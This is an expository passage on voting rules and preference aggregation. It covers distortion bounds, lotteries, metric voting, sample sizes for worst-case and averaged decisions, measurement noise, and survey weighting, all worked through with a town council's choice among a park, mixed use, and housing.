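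No deterministic rule, meaning one that doesn't use chance, has a better rate than this. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) sketch the reason in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*. Take 100 voters and 12 options. Ten popular options are each ranked first by ten voters, and the other two, X and Y, are each ranked second by 50. If the rule elects X or Y, the winner's total may be zero. Suppose it instead elects a popular option whose ten supporters all rank X second. Those supporters may like all 12 options equally, and the other voters may give the winner nothing, so its total is 10/12. If the 50 voters who rank Y second like it as much as their favourite, Y gets 25 points from them and 10/12 from the winner's supporters, which is 31 times the winner's total. With m options, this construction gives a factor of about m²/4 when m is large.

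### Why a lottery helps

The worst profile depends on which option the rule picks. If a vote between two options is evenly split, a council that picks A does worst when B's supporters care more about the outcome, and vice versa. A coin toss gives half of the total utility on average, whichever side cares more. The better option can have at most three quarters of the total, so the coin toss reduces the worst-case ratio between the better option's utility and the rule's from 3 to 1.5. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) proves that no rule can guarantee a ratio below 1.5 for two options.

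A rule by Boutilier and co-authors extends this idea to many options. With probability 1/2, it picks an option uniformly at random. Otherwise, it gives each option 1 point for each voter who ranks it first, 1/2 for each who ranks it second, 1/3 for each who ranks it third, and so on, then picks an option with probability proportional to its points.

Let W be the best option's total. A voter who ranks that option in place k values it at no more than 1/k, because she values k − 1 others at least as much and her utilities sum to 1. The option therefore has at least W points. All the options together have nH points, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, so the points-based draw picks the best option with probability at least W/(nH). The completely random draw gives an expected total of n/m. Combining the two draws, the expected total is at least

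W²/(2nH) + n/(2m) ≥ W/√(mH),

since the sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product. The distortion is at most √(mH). For 12 options this is about 6.1, compared with at least 31 for any deterministic rule. The points-based draw does well when one option has a very high total, and the random draw protects the council when none does. Ebadian and colleagues note that voters can't gain by misreporting their rankings under lotteries of this kind.

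Even with lotteries, distortion must grow at least in proportion to √m. Suppose there are 100 options, and ten of them are each ranked first by 10 of the 100 voters. Any lottery gives at least one of those ten a probability of 1/10 or less. If that option's supporters want nothing else and everyone else is indifferent among all the options, its total is 10.9, but the lottery's expected total is at most 1.9. The same construction gives the general bound. A later rule matches this growth rate, and according to *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, the best achievable distortion is between 0.5√m and 2√m when m is large.

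Ebadian and colleagues use a linear program to compute the best lottery for a given set of ballots. For the town, the lottery picks Park with probability 8/15, Mixed with 2/15 and Housing with 5/15, and its worst factor is 5/3. Mixed gets a chance because it would have the highest total if all residents liked their top two options equally. But if the residents' utilities are those in the original table, rescaled to sum to 1, the lottery's expected total is about 23% below Park's, so a council that trusts the table should build the park.

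### Distances instead of utilities

In many elections, people prefer the option closest to them, on a map or on a political spectrum. The metric model places voters and options at points in a space and measures how bad an option is for a voter by the distance between them. The voting rule still uses only rankings, and distortion is now the total distance from all voters to the chosen option divided by the smallest such total for any option.

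Suppose A and B are a mile apart. The 51 voters who prefer A live almost exactly halfway between them, and the other 49 live at B. The voters' total distance is about 74.5 miles to A and 25.5 to B, so majority rule, by choosing A, again makes the total 2.9 times as large as it would be with B. Unlike before, the worst-case factor doesn't have to grow with the number of options.

The reason is the triangle inequality, by which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Suppose at least half of n voters prefer A to B, and A and B are a distance D apart. Each of those voters is at least D/2 from B, so the total distance from all voters to B is at least nD/4. Those voters are no farther from A than from B, and each of the others is at most D farther from A, so the total distance to A exceeds the total to B by at most nD/2. That difference is at most twice B's total, so A's total is at most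 three times B's.

An option that beats every rival by majority has a factor of at most 3. When majorities form a cycle, no such option exists, but the Copeland rule still guarantees a factor of at most 5. *Approximating optimal social choice under metric preferences* reports that plurality and Borda guarantee only 2m − 1 with m options. In 2020, Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah found a deterministic rule that guarantees 3. No deterministic rule can guarantee less, because votes can split evenly.

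A simpler rule with the same guarantee is Plurality Veto. Each option starts with one point for every voter who ranks it first. The voters then take turns removing a point from whichever option they like least among those that still have points, and the last option to lose its points wins. Suppose voter v removes a point from option t, and this point came from voter w, whose favourite is t. The eventual winner, a, still had points at that moment, so v likes a at least as much as t. For any other option b, with d standing for distance,

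d(v, a) ≤ d(v, t) ≤ d(v, b) + d(b, w) + d(w, t) ≤ d(v, b) + 2d(w, b).

The last step holds because w is at least as close to her favourite as to b. Each voter removes one point and supplies one point, so adding the inequalities shows that the total distance from the voters to a is at most three times their total distance to b.

Lotteries help here too. For an evenly split vote, a coin toss reduces the factor from 3 to 2. With n voters, electing a random voter's favourite guarantees 3 − 2/n, which is hardly an improvement in a large town. Researchers conjectured that some lottery could always guarantee 2, but Charikar and Ramakrishnan showed in 2022 that none can guarantee less than about 2.1126. The best known guarantee was 2.753 in 2024, and Frank and Ye independently lowered it to 2.5 in August 2026. Shah (2026), in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, then lowered it further.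 Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, reached 2.1248, less than 0.013 above the lower limit. (Both of these papers obtained core proof ideas from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, and the 2.1248 bound also relies on a computer check.)

These newer rules use stable lotteries. In a stable 2-lottery, if we draw two options independently, a random voter has at most a one-third chance of preferring any given challenger to both. A single draw from the lottery then decides the winner, and Cai and colleagues prove that this guarantees 7/3. Shah varies the number of options drawn for the comparison, while Cai and colleagues adjust how much the stability condition depends on a challenger's position in each voter's ranking.

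A rule can achieve a constant factor with less than full rankings. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules*, study rules that use only the share of voters who prefer each option to each other option. Together with earlier results, their bounds are:

| Information | Best guarantee without chance | Best guarantee with a lottery |
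|---|---|---|
| Which option wins each pair | At most 5 | 4 |
| Vote share in each pair | Between 3.18 and 3.83 | 3 |
| Full rankings | 3 | Between 2.1126 and 2.1248 |

A committee that interviews job applicants one at a time can replace its current choice with a newcomer but can't recall anyone it has rejected. Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Distortion in Online Voting*, show that under this constraint no deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below √13, about 3.6, even with three applicants. They give a rule that guarantees about 4.2 for any number of applicants. Electing a random voter's favourite works as well as it does when all the applicants are known from the start, because a new applicant never increases an earlier one's chance of winning.

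### Asking how much people care

A single question can make a large difference to the 51–49 vote. Suppose each person's utilities sum to 1 and the council asks everyone whether their favourite is worth at least 0.75 to them. If the 51 who prefer A say no and the 49 who prefer B say yes, the council chooses B. In the worst case, everyone's favourite is worth about 0.75, which gives A a total of 50.5 and B a total of 49.5. The question therefore reduces the worst-case factor from 2.9 to 1.02. It would have helped less if everyone had said no, because the council would then choose A and the worst-case factor would be about 1.65.

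For larger elections, Shah reports how distortion depends on the number of questions each voter answers about her utilities. Each voter ranks the m options and states her exact utility for a fixed number q of them. If there are at least as many voters as options, distortion grows in proportion to m^(1/q). With 100 options, and ignoring constant factors, distortion is 100 with one question, 10 with two and about 3 with four.

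Few people can state an exact utility, so it is more practical to ask voters to tick every option worth at least a given amount to them. *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (2026) finds that with m options, t such thresholds and a fixed number of winners, the best lottery has a distortion of order m^(1/(t+1)). One threshold therefore gives a distortion of order √m, the same as a complete ranking, and a second threshold reduces the distortion to the order of the cube root of m.

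Shah also reports how much voters must communicate to achieve distortion d. With m options, each voter must send roughly m/d bits, or m/d³ if the council may choose its questions at random. For 100 options and d = 10, that is about 10 bits without random questions, up to logarithmic factors, while a complete ranking takes about 525. A council that can ask for only a little information should probably ask how strongly people feel before asking them to rank their least favourite options.

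The drawback is that people can exaggerate. If the 51 lukewarm voters realise that saying yes helps A, they can say yes too, and the council will be back to choosing A. Lotteries based on rankings can avoid this problem. *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, 2013) gives a lottery in which nobody can gain by misreporting their ranking. With m options, its expected total utility is at least of order m^(−3/4) times the highest possible total.

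### Doubts about the measure

The worst profile can be implausible. In the 51–49 vote, it requires almost everyone on the winning side to be lukewarm and everyone on the other side to be passionate. If the average voter on each side gave her favourite 0.75, the totals would be 50.5 for A and 49.5 for B, and majority rule would be right. Similarly, the Borda rule has unlimited distortion but does well in Pivato's model of a large population.

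Average-case studies replace the worst profile with a typical one, so their results depend on what counts as typical. *Beyond the worst case* (2023) considers impartial culture electorates, in which every ranking is equally likely. This test can be too easy, because if voters' utilities are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, all the options have nearly equal total utility in a large electorate, and even a random choice does well. Anshelevich and colleagues describe a more informative result, in which drawing two candidates at random from the voters lowers the distortion of majority rule in the metric model from 3 to between 1.5 and 2.

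Another approach keeps the worst-case analysis but restricts which utility profiles are allowed. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) assumes that utilities are linear in d features of the options. Every deterministic rule then has a worst-case distortion at least of order d², which may be much smaller than m² if, for example, a hundred building plans differ in only a few features. Plurality's distortion still grows with the number of options.

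The worst case deserves more weight when strong feelings are likely to be concentrated on one side. If a vote decides whether to demolish a block of flats, the tenants have far more at stake than other residents who would gain a better view. The council then has a specific reason to worry about the worst case in the distortion bound.

A more serious objection is that the results depend on the scale. If each person's utilities run from 0 to 1 instead of summing to 1, every voter in a two-option election gives 1 to her favourite and 0 to the other. The totals in the 51–49 vote become 51 and 49, and majority rule has a distortion of 1. The 2.9-fold loss disappears because, with only two options, this scale can't represent a lukewarm voter.

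The choice of model can also reverse the ranking of rules. Suppose three voters have different favourites and all rank a fourth option second. The fourth option beats each of the others by two votes to one, so in the metric model its total distance from the voters is at most three times the lowest. In the utility model, where each voter's utilities sum to 1, it may be worth nothing to anyone. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) presents rules with nearly optimal guarantees in both models. One of its lotteries has a distortion of order √m × H in the utility model, where H is again 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. These rules suit a council that can't decide between the models, but they don't justify either model's scale.

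A rule with low distortion can still minimize the total cost at one person's expense. Suppose 99 residents live in a village and one lives a mile away. A clinic in the village gives the lowest total distance, 1 mile. A clinic halfway would raise the total to 50 miles but halve the longest journey. Cai and colleagues cite a result that limits this problem in the metric model: a rule with distortion D for total cost has distortion at most D + 2 for any monotone symmetric norm of the costs. Such a norm combines people's costs in a way that treats everyone alike and never falls when someone's cost rises. The longest journey is one example. Plurality Veto has D = 3, so the highest cost it imposes on any voter is at most 5 times the lowest achievable. The Copeland rule also has distortion 5 for the median voter's cost, the best any deterministic rule can guarantee.

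The utility model has no such protection. Suppose two voters disagree about A and B, and the council picks A. B's supporter may get nothing from A, while A's supporter may like both equally. In that case, B would have given each of them a utility of at least 0.5. The rankings don't show whether this is so, and picking B would carry the same risk. A coin toss gives both voters an expected utility of at least 0.5, but one of them may still end up with nothing.

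## How many people must be sampled to define the uncertainty set

The council needs a source for its two possible rows for Carla. Suppose she never answers the survey, so the council asks other residents in similar circumstances and treats every taste it finds among them as one she might have. The uncertainty set then depends on whom the council asks. Even if the sample is fair and random and everybody replies (non-response and self-selection are separate problems), the number of people the council needs depends on how it will use their answers.

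### Shares and coverage

Averaging over preferences requires an accurate estimate of the share of people who hold each one. If 90% of people like Carla love parks and the rest love housing, the expected totals are 21.2 for Park, 15 for Mixed and 11.8 for Housing. The share in a sample will be slightly off, but Park still wins if the estimate is above 5/16. With a sample of ten people, the chance that the estimate falls below 5/16 is less than 1 in 100,000. If the true share were 35%, the council would have to ask about 440 people for a 95% chance of an estimate above 5/16. But a mistake would then matter little, because the expected totals would be 16.8 for Park and 16.2 for Housing.

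A worst-case rule doesn't use the share of people who hold each preference, so the sample only needs coverage, meaning that it includes every kind of preference found in the population. Suppose the council asks ten people like Carla and all of them love parks. Its uncertainty set then has one profile, with totals of 22, 15 and 11, so a council that chooses the option with the highest worst-case total builds Park. If one of the ten had loved housing, the set would have two profiles, the lowest totals would be 14, 15 and 11, and the council would build Mixed. If 10% of such people love housing, a sample of ten misses them all with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

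In general, a random sample of n people includes at least one member of a group that makes up a share s of a large population with probability

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

For this to reach 95%, the council must ask:

| Group's share of the population | People needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The sample size needed for a 95% chance of including at least one person with a certain taste is approximately three divided by the share of the population that has it. Conversely, if 300 people answer and none of them has the taste, the council can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the population has it. These numbers are the same for a city and a country because the formula doesn't include population size.

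However, they apply to one group at a time. If there are ten kinds of taste and each makes up 10% of the population, the council must ask 51 people for a 95% chance of hearing from all ten. And if one resident out of 10,000 has a taste nobody else shares, the council must ask 9,500 people for a 95% chance of including her.

### A guarantee that holds for most people

Tastes often don't fall into a few kinds, since each resident may value the options slightly differently. The council can then ask what share of the population would fare worse than the worst-off person in the sample. For a single option picked in advance, such as Park, it again needs 29 people, the first number in the table. If more than 10% of residents would get less from Park than anyone in the sample, the sample must have missed all of them, and the chance of that with 29 people is below 5%.

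If the council picks the option after seeing the answers, it needs a larger sample, because it may pick an option that happens to suit the people it asked. With three options, the chance of being misled is at most three times as large, and 39 people are enough.

This way of counting doesn't work for lotteries, because there are infinitely many of them. Suppose the council looks for the lottery over Park, Mixed and Housing that gives the worst-off person in the sample the highest expected utility. It solves

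maximize t, subject to q_P uᵢ(Park) + q_M uᵢ(Mixed) + q_H uᵢ(Housing) ≥ t for every sampled person i,

where the three probabilities are non-negative and sum to 1. The number t is the level that the lottery guarantees to everyone in the sample. The problem has three unknowns, which are t and two of the probabilities, since the third probability is whatever remains.

Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved a theorem about problems of this kind, which engineers call scenario programs. The objective is linear, there are d unknowns, and each of N independently sampled cases adds a convex constraint. Let V be the share of the whole population whose constraints the solution violates. In the council's problem, V is the share of residents who get less than t. For any ε between 0 and 1, the theorem states that

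P(V > ε) ≤ sum from i = 0 to d − 1 of C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from N. The right-hand side is the probability of getting fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. When d is 1, it is just (1 − ε)ᴺ, the chance that a sample misses a group with share ε.

For the lottery, d is 3. With ε = 0.1 and N = 61, the three terms are 0.0016, 0.0110 and 0.0365, which sum to 0.049. So a sample of 61 people is enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the guaranteed level fails for at most 10% of the population. To lower that to 1%, the council would need to sample 628 people.

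The proof starts from the fact that at most d of the sampled people determine the solution, in the sense that removing any of the others would leave it unchanged. Take a problem in which exactly d people always do. If the solution they determine fails a share α of the population, each of the other N − d people is satisfied with probability 1 − α, so all of them are satisfied with probability (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵈ. Every sample has exactly one such group of d, so the probabilities for all the possible groups must sum to 1, whatever the sample size. Only one distribution of α makes this true, and under it the chance that α is at most a is aᵈ. Adding up the cases where α exceeds ε then gives the formula, which is exact for these problems. Campi and Garatti show that it is an upper bound for all the others. (An earlier bound, which they improve on, would have required 159 people for the lottery instead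 of 61.)

The council can use this result without knowing how tastes are distributed, which makes it unusually practical. But in a town of 10,000, as many as 1,000 residents may still get less than t. The theorem puts no limit on how much less, and those residents may all be in the same position, such as families who will have to leave town if nobody builds flats. The 95% also means that if many towns drew samples this way, up to one in twenty could end up with a level that more than 10% of residents fall below.

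### Samples that find the best average

A council that cares about averages also chooses after it sees the answers. Like Pivato's planner, it therefore needs estimates that are accurate for every option at once. If utilities run from 0 to 1, a standard bound says that the chance of any of K sample averages being off by more than ε is at most

2K × exp(−2nε²),

where n is the number of people. With three options, 958 people give a 95% chance that every average is within 0.05 of the truth. With a hundred options, 1,659 people are enough. The council's choice is then at most 0.1 worse than the best option, since the sample may overrate the chosen option by 0.05 and underrate the best one by 0.05.

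*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) extends this reasoning to decisions on many issues at once. Each item in the sample is one person's opinion on one issue. The group must adopt a list of answers to all the issues, and a list's score is the probability that it agrees with a randomly drawn person on a randomly drawn issue. The sample size needed depends on how flexible the permitted lists are. Qiu measures this flexibility by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of issues on which the permitted lists offer every combination of answers. If the group can answer ten yes-or-no questions however it likes, the dimension is 10. If it must adopt one of three different packages of answers, the dimension is only 1, because it would take four packages to offer every combination of answers to two questions.

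Qiu's bound for yes-or-no issues says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every permitted list scores within ε of its true value if the number of sampled opinions is at least

(c/ε²) × VC × (log VC + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)).

The list that agrees with the most opinions in the sample is then within 2ε of the best permitted list. For k issues with m possible outcomes each, and any scoring rule with bounded scores, a sufficient number is

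(c/ε²) × (k m log m + log(1/δ)).

The first term in the brackets reflects how many results are possible. Each issue has m! rankings of its outcomes, so there are (m!)ᵏ combinations, and the logarithm of that number is roughly k m log m.

Qiu doesn't specify the constant c, so these bounds show how quickly the sample must grow, but not how many people it must include. The bounds also apply only to averages. A group that makes up 1% of the population can change a list's score by at most 0.01, so a list can score very close to the best even if it contradicts all of that group's preferences. Larger samples don't remove Arrow's problem either. Qiu proves that when issues have three or more outcomes and every combination is permitted, no sample-based rule can satisfy probabilistic versions of the Pareto principle and independence of irrelevant alternatives while also giving a stable verdict on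 every pair that doesn't split the population evenly.

In elections, the sample only has to identify the winner, so its size depends on how close the result is. Bhattacharyya and Dey (2015), in *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections*, measure closeness by the margin of victory, the smallest number of ballots that would have to change for a different candidate to win. In a 55–45 vote this is 5% of the ballots, and a random sample of about 270 voters has a 95% chance of identifying the winner. In a 51–49 vote the margin is 1%, a fifth as large, and the sample has to include about 6,800 voters, 25 times as many.

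With m candidates, a margin of at least a share ε of the ballots and a probability of error of at most δ, the following numbers of ballots are enough, up to a constant factor:

| Rule | Ballots to sample |
|---|---|
| Plurality, with or without a runoff | log(1/δ) / ε² |
| Approval, Borda, Simpson, Bucklin | log(m/δ) / ε² |
| Copeland | log³(m/δ) / ε² |
| Single transferable vote | m²(m + log(1/δ)) / ε² |

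None of these sample sizes depends on the number of voters. Under plurality, the number of candidates doesn't matter either, because most candidates on a long list must have small vote shares, and sampling errors are smaller for small shares. The sample size given for the single transferable vote may be far larger than necessary, since the paper's best lower bound for it is the same as for plurality.

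The proofs also give constants for some rules. With three candidates, a margin of 10% and a 5% chance of error, approval voting needs at most 958 ballots. Borda needs at most 3,830, because a margin of 10% guarantees only that the winner leads by at least 5% of the maximum possible score.

A pollster doesn't know the margin in advance, so she may not know how many people to ask. *Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling* (2015) shows that she can estimate the margin from a sample whose size is also independent of the number of voters. The estimate must allow for an error of some fixed share of the electorate, because a single vote might decide the result. For elections decided district by district, *Sampling-Based Winner Prediction in District-Based Elections* (2022) gives a method for unknown margins, but it works only with two candidates.

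Citizens' assemblies let the sample itself decide. *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (Caragiannis, Micha and Peters, 2024) studies randomly chosen panels in the metric model, where people prefer options closer to them, and assumes that a panel picks the option with the lowest total distance to its own members. With m options, a panel of order ln(m/ε)/ε² people is enough to bring the whole population's expected total distance to the chosen option within a factor of 1 + ε of the lowest possible, however large the population is. When the number of options has no limit, any method that gives all n people the same chance of a seat on a panel of k still guarantees an expected factor of at most 3 − 2k/n.

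These are expected values, and an unlucky panel can do much worse. Suppose 997 people live in a village, three live a mile away, and a randomly drawn panel of three chooses where to build a clinic. If the panel consists of the three outsiders, it builds the clinic beside their homes, and the total distance is 997 miles instead of 3. The chance of drawing that panel is about 1 in 166 million. Caragiannis and colleagues show that a method called Fair Greedy Capture keeps the total distance within a constant factor of the minimum for every panel it might draw. It uses information about how similar people are to give each sufficiently large group enough seats. But their guarantee of a good expected result requires larger panels, of order ln(m/ε)/ε³.

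### Noise in a minimum

So far the council has learned each person's utilities exactly. Real answers contain errors, which tend to cancel out in an average but make the minimum too low, especially in large samples. Suppose everyone's true utility for an option is 5, and the council measures each person's utility with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1 point. With 100 people, the average measurement is typically within about 0.1 points of the truth. But the lowest measurement is on average 1.54 points too low with 10 people and 2.51 points too low with 100.

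This can lead the council to choose a worse option. Suppose everyone values a new design for the lot at 5 and a familiar playing field at 4. People find it harder to judge a design they have never seen, so the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 1 for the design and 0.3 for the field. With two people, the lowest measurement averages 4.44 for the design and 3.83 for the field, so maximin over people favours the design. With ten people the averages are 3.46 and 3.54, and with a hundred they are 2.49 and 3.25. In both cases maximin favours the field, which everyone values less.

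The council therefore needs a large sample to find small minorities, but noise makes the lowest score in a large sample misleading. To have a 95% chance of including someone from a 1% minority, the council has to ask 299 people. Even if all 299 had the same tastes, the lowest measurement would be almost 2.9 standard deviations too low, so the council couldn't easily tell a real minority from a few bad measurements. It could ask each person more questions. Averaging nine independent answers per person would cut the standard deviation to a third, and the lowest of the 299 scores would then be too low by less than one of the original standard deviations. The council could ask fewer extra questions by going back only to the person with the lowest score and relying only on her new answers, though this may overlook someone whose first answers were too favourable.

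The scenario theorem doesn't correct for noise. If the council applies it to measured utilities, the 10% limit applies to the share of residents who would *report* an expected utility below t.

### How much of the sample to keep

The council can also decide how much influence unusual answers should have. Suppose it asks 100 residents how they weigh green space against homes. Sixty put a weight of 0.8 on green space, 39 put 0.4, and one puts 0. As before, a resident with weight w values Park at 1 + 8w, Mixed at 4 and Housing at 9 − 8w.

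The simplest set is the full range, from the lowest weight in the sample to the highest. A percentile box leaves out the extremes, for instance by running from the 5th percentile to the 95th. For a bootstrap interval, the council draws 100 answers from its own sample with replacement, computes their average, repeats this thousands of times, and keeps the middle 95% of the averages. A distributional ball contains every distribution of tastes within a given distance of the one in the sample. Here the council might allow up to 10% of the residents to have a different one of the three weights, and judge each option by its lowest average. The results are:

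| Set | Weight on green space | Park | Mixed | Housing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full range | 0 to 0.8 | 1 | 4 | 2.6 | Mixed |
| Percentile box | 0.4 to 0.8 | 4.2 | 4 | 2.6 | Park |
| Bootstrap interval | 0.60 to 0.68 (average) | 5.8 | 4 | 3.6 | Park |
| Distributional ball | 0.56 to 0.68 (average) | 5.4 | 4 | 3.6 | Park |

With the full range, one resident's answer changes the decision for the other 99. If she answered by mistake, the council gives up the park for no reason. The percentile box prevents this, but it also excludes her answer if she meant it, and it would still exclude answers like hers if the council asked a million residents and 1% of them agreed with her. There is little point in sampling 299 people to find a 1% minority if the council then cuts off 5% at each end.

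The bootstrap interval measures how precisely the council knows the residents' average weight, so it narrows as the sample grows, even if the residents disagree just as much. It doesn't contain any resident's actual weight. The interval is appropriate when all the answers are noisy measurements of one person's weight, or when the council only cares about the average, but it doesn't protect people whose weights are far from the average.

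A distributional ball suits a council that wants to add up utilities but doesn't trust the share of each taste in its sample. The size of the ball can depend on the number of people sampled. With two kinds of taste, a standard bound puts the true share within 14 percentage points of the sample share for 100 people and within about 4 for 1,000, with 95% confidence. But if the ball includes only tastes in the sample, a taste that nobody reported gets no weight.

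### Repeated answers from a language model

Sometimes language models answer in place of people. In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) had them play the stakeholders in a hospital or clinic and built percentile boxes and bootstrap intervals from their answers.

The researchers had a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, play the roles of patient intake, doctor and scheduler at an outpatient clinic. In each role, the model rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and the doctor's overtime from 1 to 9. The researchers wrote ten descriptions of a clinic, made four versions of each (including one that left the description out), and collected twenty answers per role and version, 2,400 in all. They converted the average ratings into weights that sum to 1. They then tried three ways of revising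 the ratings over three rounds. In the first, they gave the model the other roles' scores. In the second, they gave it the other roles' arguments as well. The third used no language model and moved each score 35% of the way toward the group average in every round.

Each of the four versions had an initial set of weights and three revised sets, which gave 16 percentile boxes in total. For each box, the researchers compared the schedule that was best at the average weights with the schedule whose worst weighted cost over the box was lowest. The two schedules differed for 10 of the 16 boxes.

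The box mattered a lot in the case with high projected overtime. The average weights there, after the exchange of arguments, were 0.405 on waiting, 0.178 on idle time and 0.418 on overtime. The best schedule at those weights had 50 minutes of waiting, 15 of idle time and 6 of overtime. The cautious schedule had 23, 25 and 16. It had more overtime, even though overtime had the largest average weight, because the box allowed a weight of up to 0.554 on waiting, and at that weight 50 minutes of waiting added heavily to the cost. The cautious schedule lowered the worst-case cost by 4.4% but raised the cost at the average weights by 3.2%. Because a percentile box limits each weight separately, it can include combinations of weights that the model never gave in any role.

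The boxes also depended heavily on how the researchers processed the answers, although nobody learned anything new about patients during the processing. In the version with an unmodified clinic description, the weight on waiting ranged from 0.253 to 0.400 at first, from 0.283 to 0.346 after mechanical averaging, and from 0.286 to 0.615 after the exchange of arguments. The corresponding cautious schedules had 50, 86 and 23 minutes of waiting.

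Boresta and colleagues had two larger models choose one plan from each pair of emergency department plans, one with shorter waits and the other with fewer opening hours for a minor injuries unit. For each combination of model and role, they estimated the weight on waiting from 48 choices and computed a bootstrap interval. For two of the three roles played by the smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, the interval ran from 0 to 1, so it excluded no possible weight. The narrowest interval was 0.58 to 0.80, for the operations role played by Qwen3.5-27B. The cautious choice differed from the average-weight choice in five of the six combinations.

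Even a narrow interval would be weak evidence here, because the choices depended on which plan came first. When the researchers swapped the order, the 9B model chose the same plan for only 19% to 26% of the pairs, depending on its role, and the 27B model for 29% to 61%. The waiting times and opening hours clearly helped to predict the model's choices, beyond what the order predicted, in only two of the six combinations. The bootstrap measures the uncertainty within a statistical model of the choices, so it can't detect errors in that statistical model.

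Boresta and colleagues don't claim that the weights represent real patients, doctors or managers. Repeating a question samples the randomness in one language model's output, and changing the clinic description samples its reactions to different prompts. Twenty-nine repetitions give a 95% chance of seeing an answer that the model gives a tenth of the time, but not of seeing a preference that a tenth of patients hold. Thousands more would estimate the model's average answer precisely, but wouldn't remove any bias in it. Researchers would have to ask patients to find out whether the boxes contain their actual weights. Boresta and colleagues propose giving people the same tasks as the next step.

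## What happens when some groups are missing from the sample

If the sample is random, 29 answers give the council a 95% chance of hearing from at least one member of a 10% minority. But real surveys miss some people, and rarely at random. Sometimes people are missing for the same reason that they want something different. For example, a parent with two jobs may need a cheaper flat and have no time for a questionnaire.

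### How people drop out

The council draws its sample from a list, such as the electoral register, so it can't pick anyone who isn't listed. The register leaves out children, many recent arrivals, and families who would move to the town if the council built flats. Those families may have more to gain from Housing than anyone who lives there now.

Other people are on a list but never hear from the organisers. Organisers of a national citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen residents discuss a policy and make recommendations, may send invitations to only some towns. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) develops algorithms for allocating the invitations and tests them on data from a German assembly on nutrition. Even if every town had a reasonable chance of receiving invitations, people in the towns left out can't take part.

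Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) report in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* that typically only 2% to 5% of people who get an invitation letter respond, and that graduates are more likely than others to accept.

Organisations sometimes speak for people who haven't been consulted. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes a project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes donated food to food pantries and similar organisations. A few dozen people voted on where donations should go. They were the charity's employees and volunteers, and representatives of the organisations that give and receive the food. These groups were well informed, but they didn't include the people who eat the food. A pantry's representative casts a single vote even if the pantry's clients disagree.

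### The effect on each rule

Suppose a group makes up a share s of the population and its members answer r times as often as everyone else. Their share of the answers is

sr / (1 − s + sr).

If a group makes up 10% of the population but answers half as often as everyone else, it supplies about 5.3% of the answers. The council then needs 56 answers to have a 95% chance of hearing from at least one member of the group, compared with 29 if the group answered at the same rate as everyone else. It needs 272 if the group answers a tenth as often, and no number is enough if the group never answers.

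Averages can mislead even when every taste appears in the sample, if some groups answer less often than others. Suppose 40% of people love parks, as Carla does, and 60% want housing. The expected totals are then 17.2 for Park and 15.8 for Housing. But if the park lovers answer half as often as the others, they make up only 25% of the answers, and the council calculates 16 for Park and 17 for Housing. Asking more people in the same way would make the council more confident in the wrong choice. In a poll, a 55% majority likewise looks like a minority if its members answer less than 82% as often as everyone else.

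A low response rate affects worst-case rules less. If at least one park lover answers, the uncertainty set contains both of Carla's rows, so maximin over the possible totals selects Mixed and minimax regret selects Park, as before. If no park lover answers, only the housing row remains and both rules select Housing.

### Weighting and post-stratification

Surveyors usually correct for uneven response by giving more weight to people from groups that answered less. Post-stratification does this after the answers are in, using a trait whose distribution in the population is known. Suppose a census shows that 40% of people like Carla rent their homes and 60% own them, and the council has 100 answers:

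| | Renters | Owners |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 40% | 60% |
| Number who answered | 20 | 80 |
| Number of these who love parks | 2 | 32 |
| Share of these who love parks | 10% | 40% |
| Weight of each answer | 2 | 0.75 |

The council first divides the answers into renters and owners and finds the share of park lovers in each group. It then averages the two shares, using the population shares as weights:

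0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 40% = 28%.

This is the same as counting each renter's answer 40/20 = 2 times and each owner's 60/80 = 0.75 times. Without the correction, the share would have been 34%. Park is chosen only if the share is above 31.25%, so the correction changes the choice from Park to Housing.

Weighting also makes the estimate less precise, because the result depends more on fewer people. A standard approximation of the effective sample size divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. Here that is 10,000/125, so the 100 answers give about as much precision as 80 equally weighted ones.

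The method assumes that renters who answered are like renters who didn't. If the renters who had time for the survey are mostly retired and the rest have small children, doubling the retired renters' weight won't reveal what the parents want. If only one renter had answered, her answer would have a weight of 40 and represent all renters. If none had, there would be no answers to weight. The council could then merge renters with owners, but only by assuming that the two groups want the same things.

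Survey weights don't change the result of a maximin rule that uses every taste in the sample. If one respondent favors housing, her taste is in the set whether her answer has a weight of 0.01 or 40. If no one who favors housing responds, reweighting the people who favor parks can't add that taste. But weighting can help if the council trims the set. If the people who care least about green space are 10% of the population but only 4% of the respondents, a box that starts at the 5th percentile of the weight on green space leaves them out. Weighting their answers back up to 10% brings them back in.

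An open survey can also give one unusual respondent too much influence. If 999 people like Carla say they love parks and a developer's cousin from another town submits the housing row, the expected total for Park falls only from 22 to 21.992, but the maximin choice changes from Park to Mixed.

### Drawing a citizens' assembly

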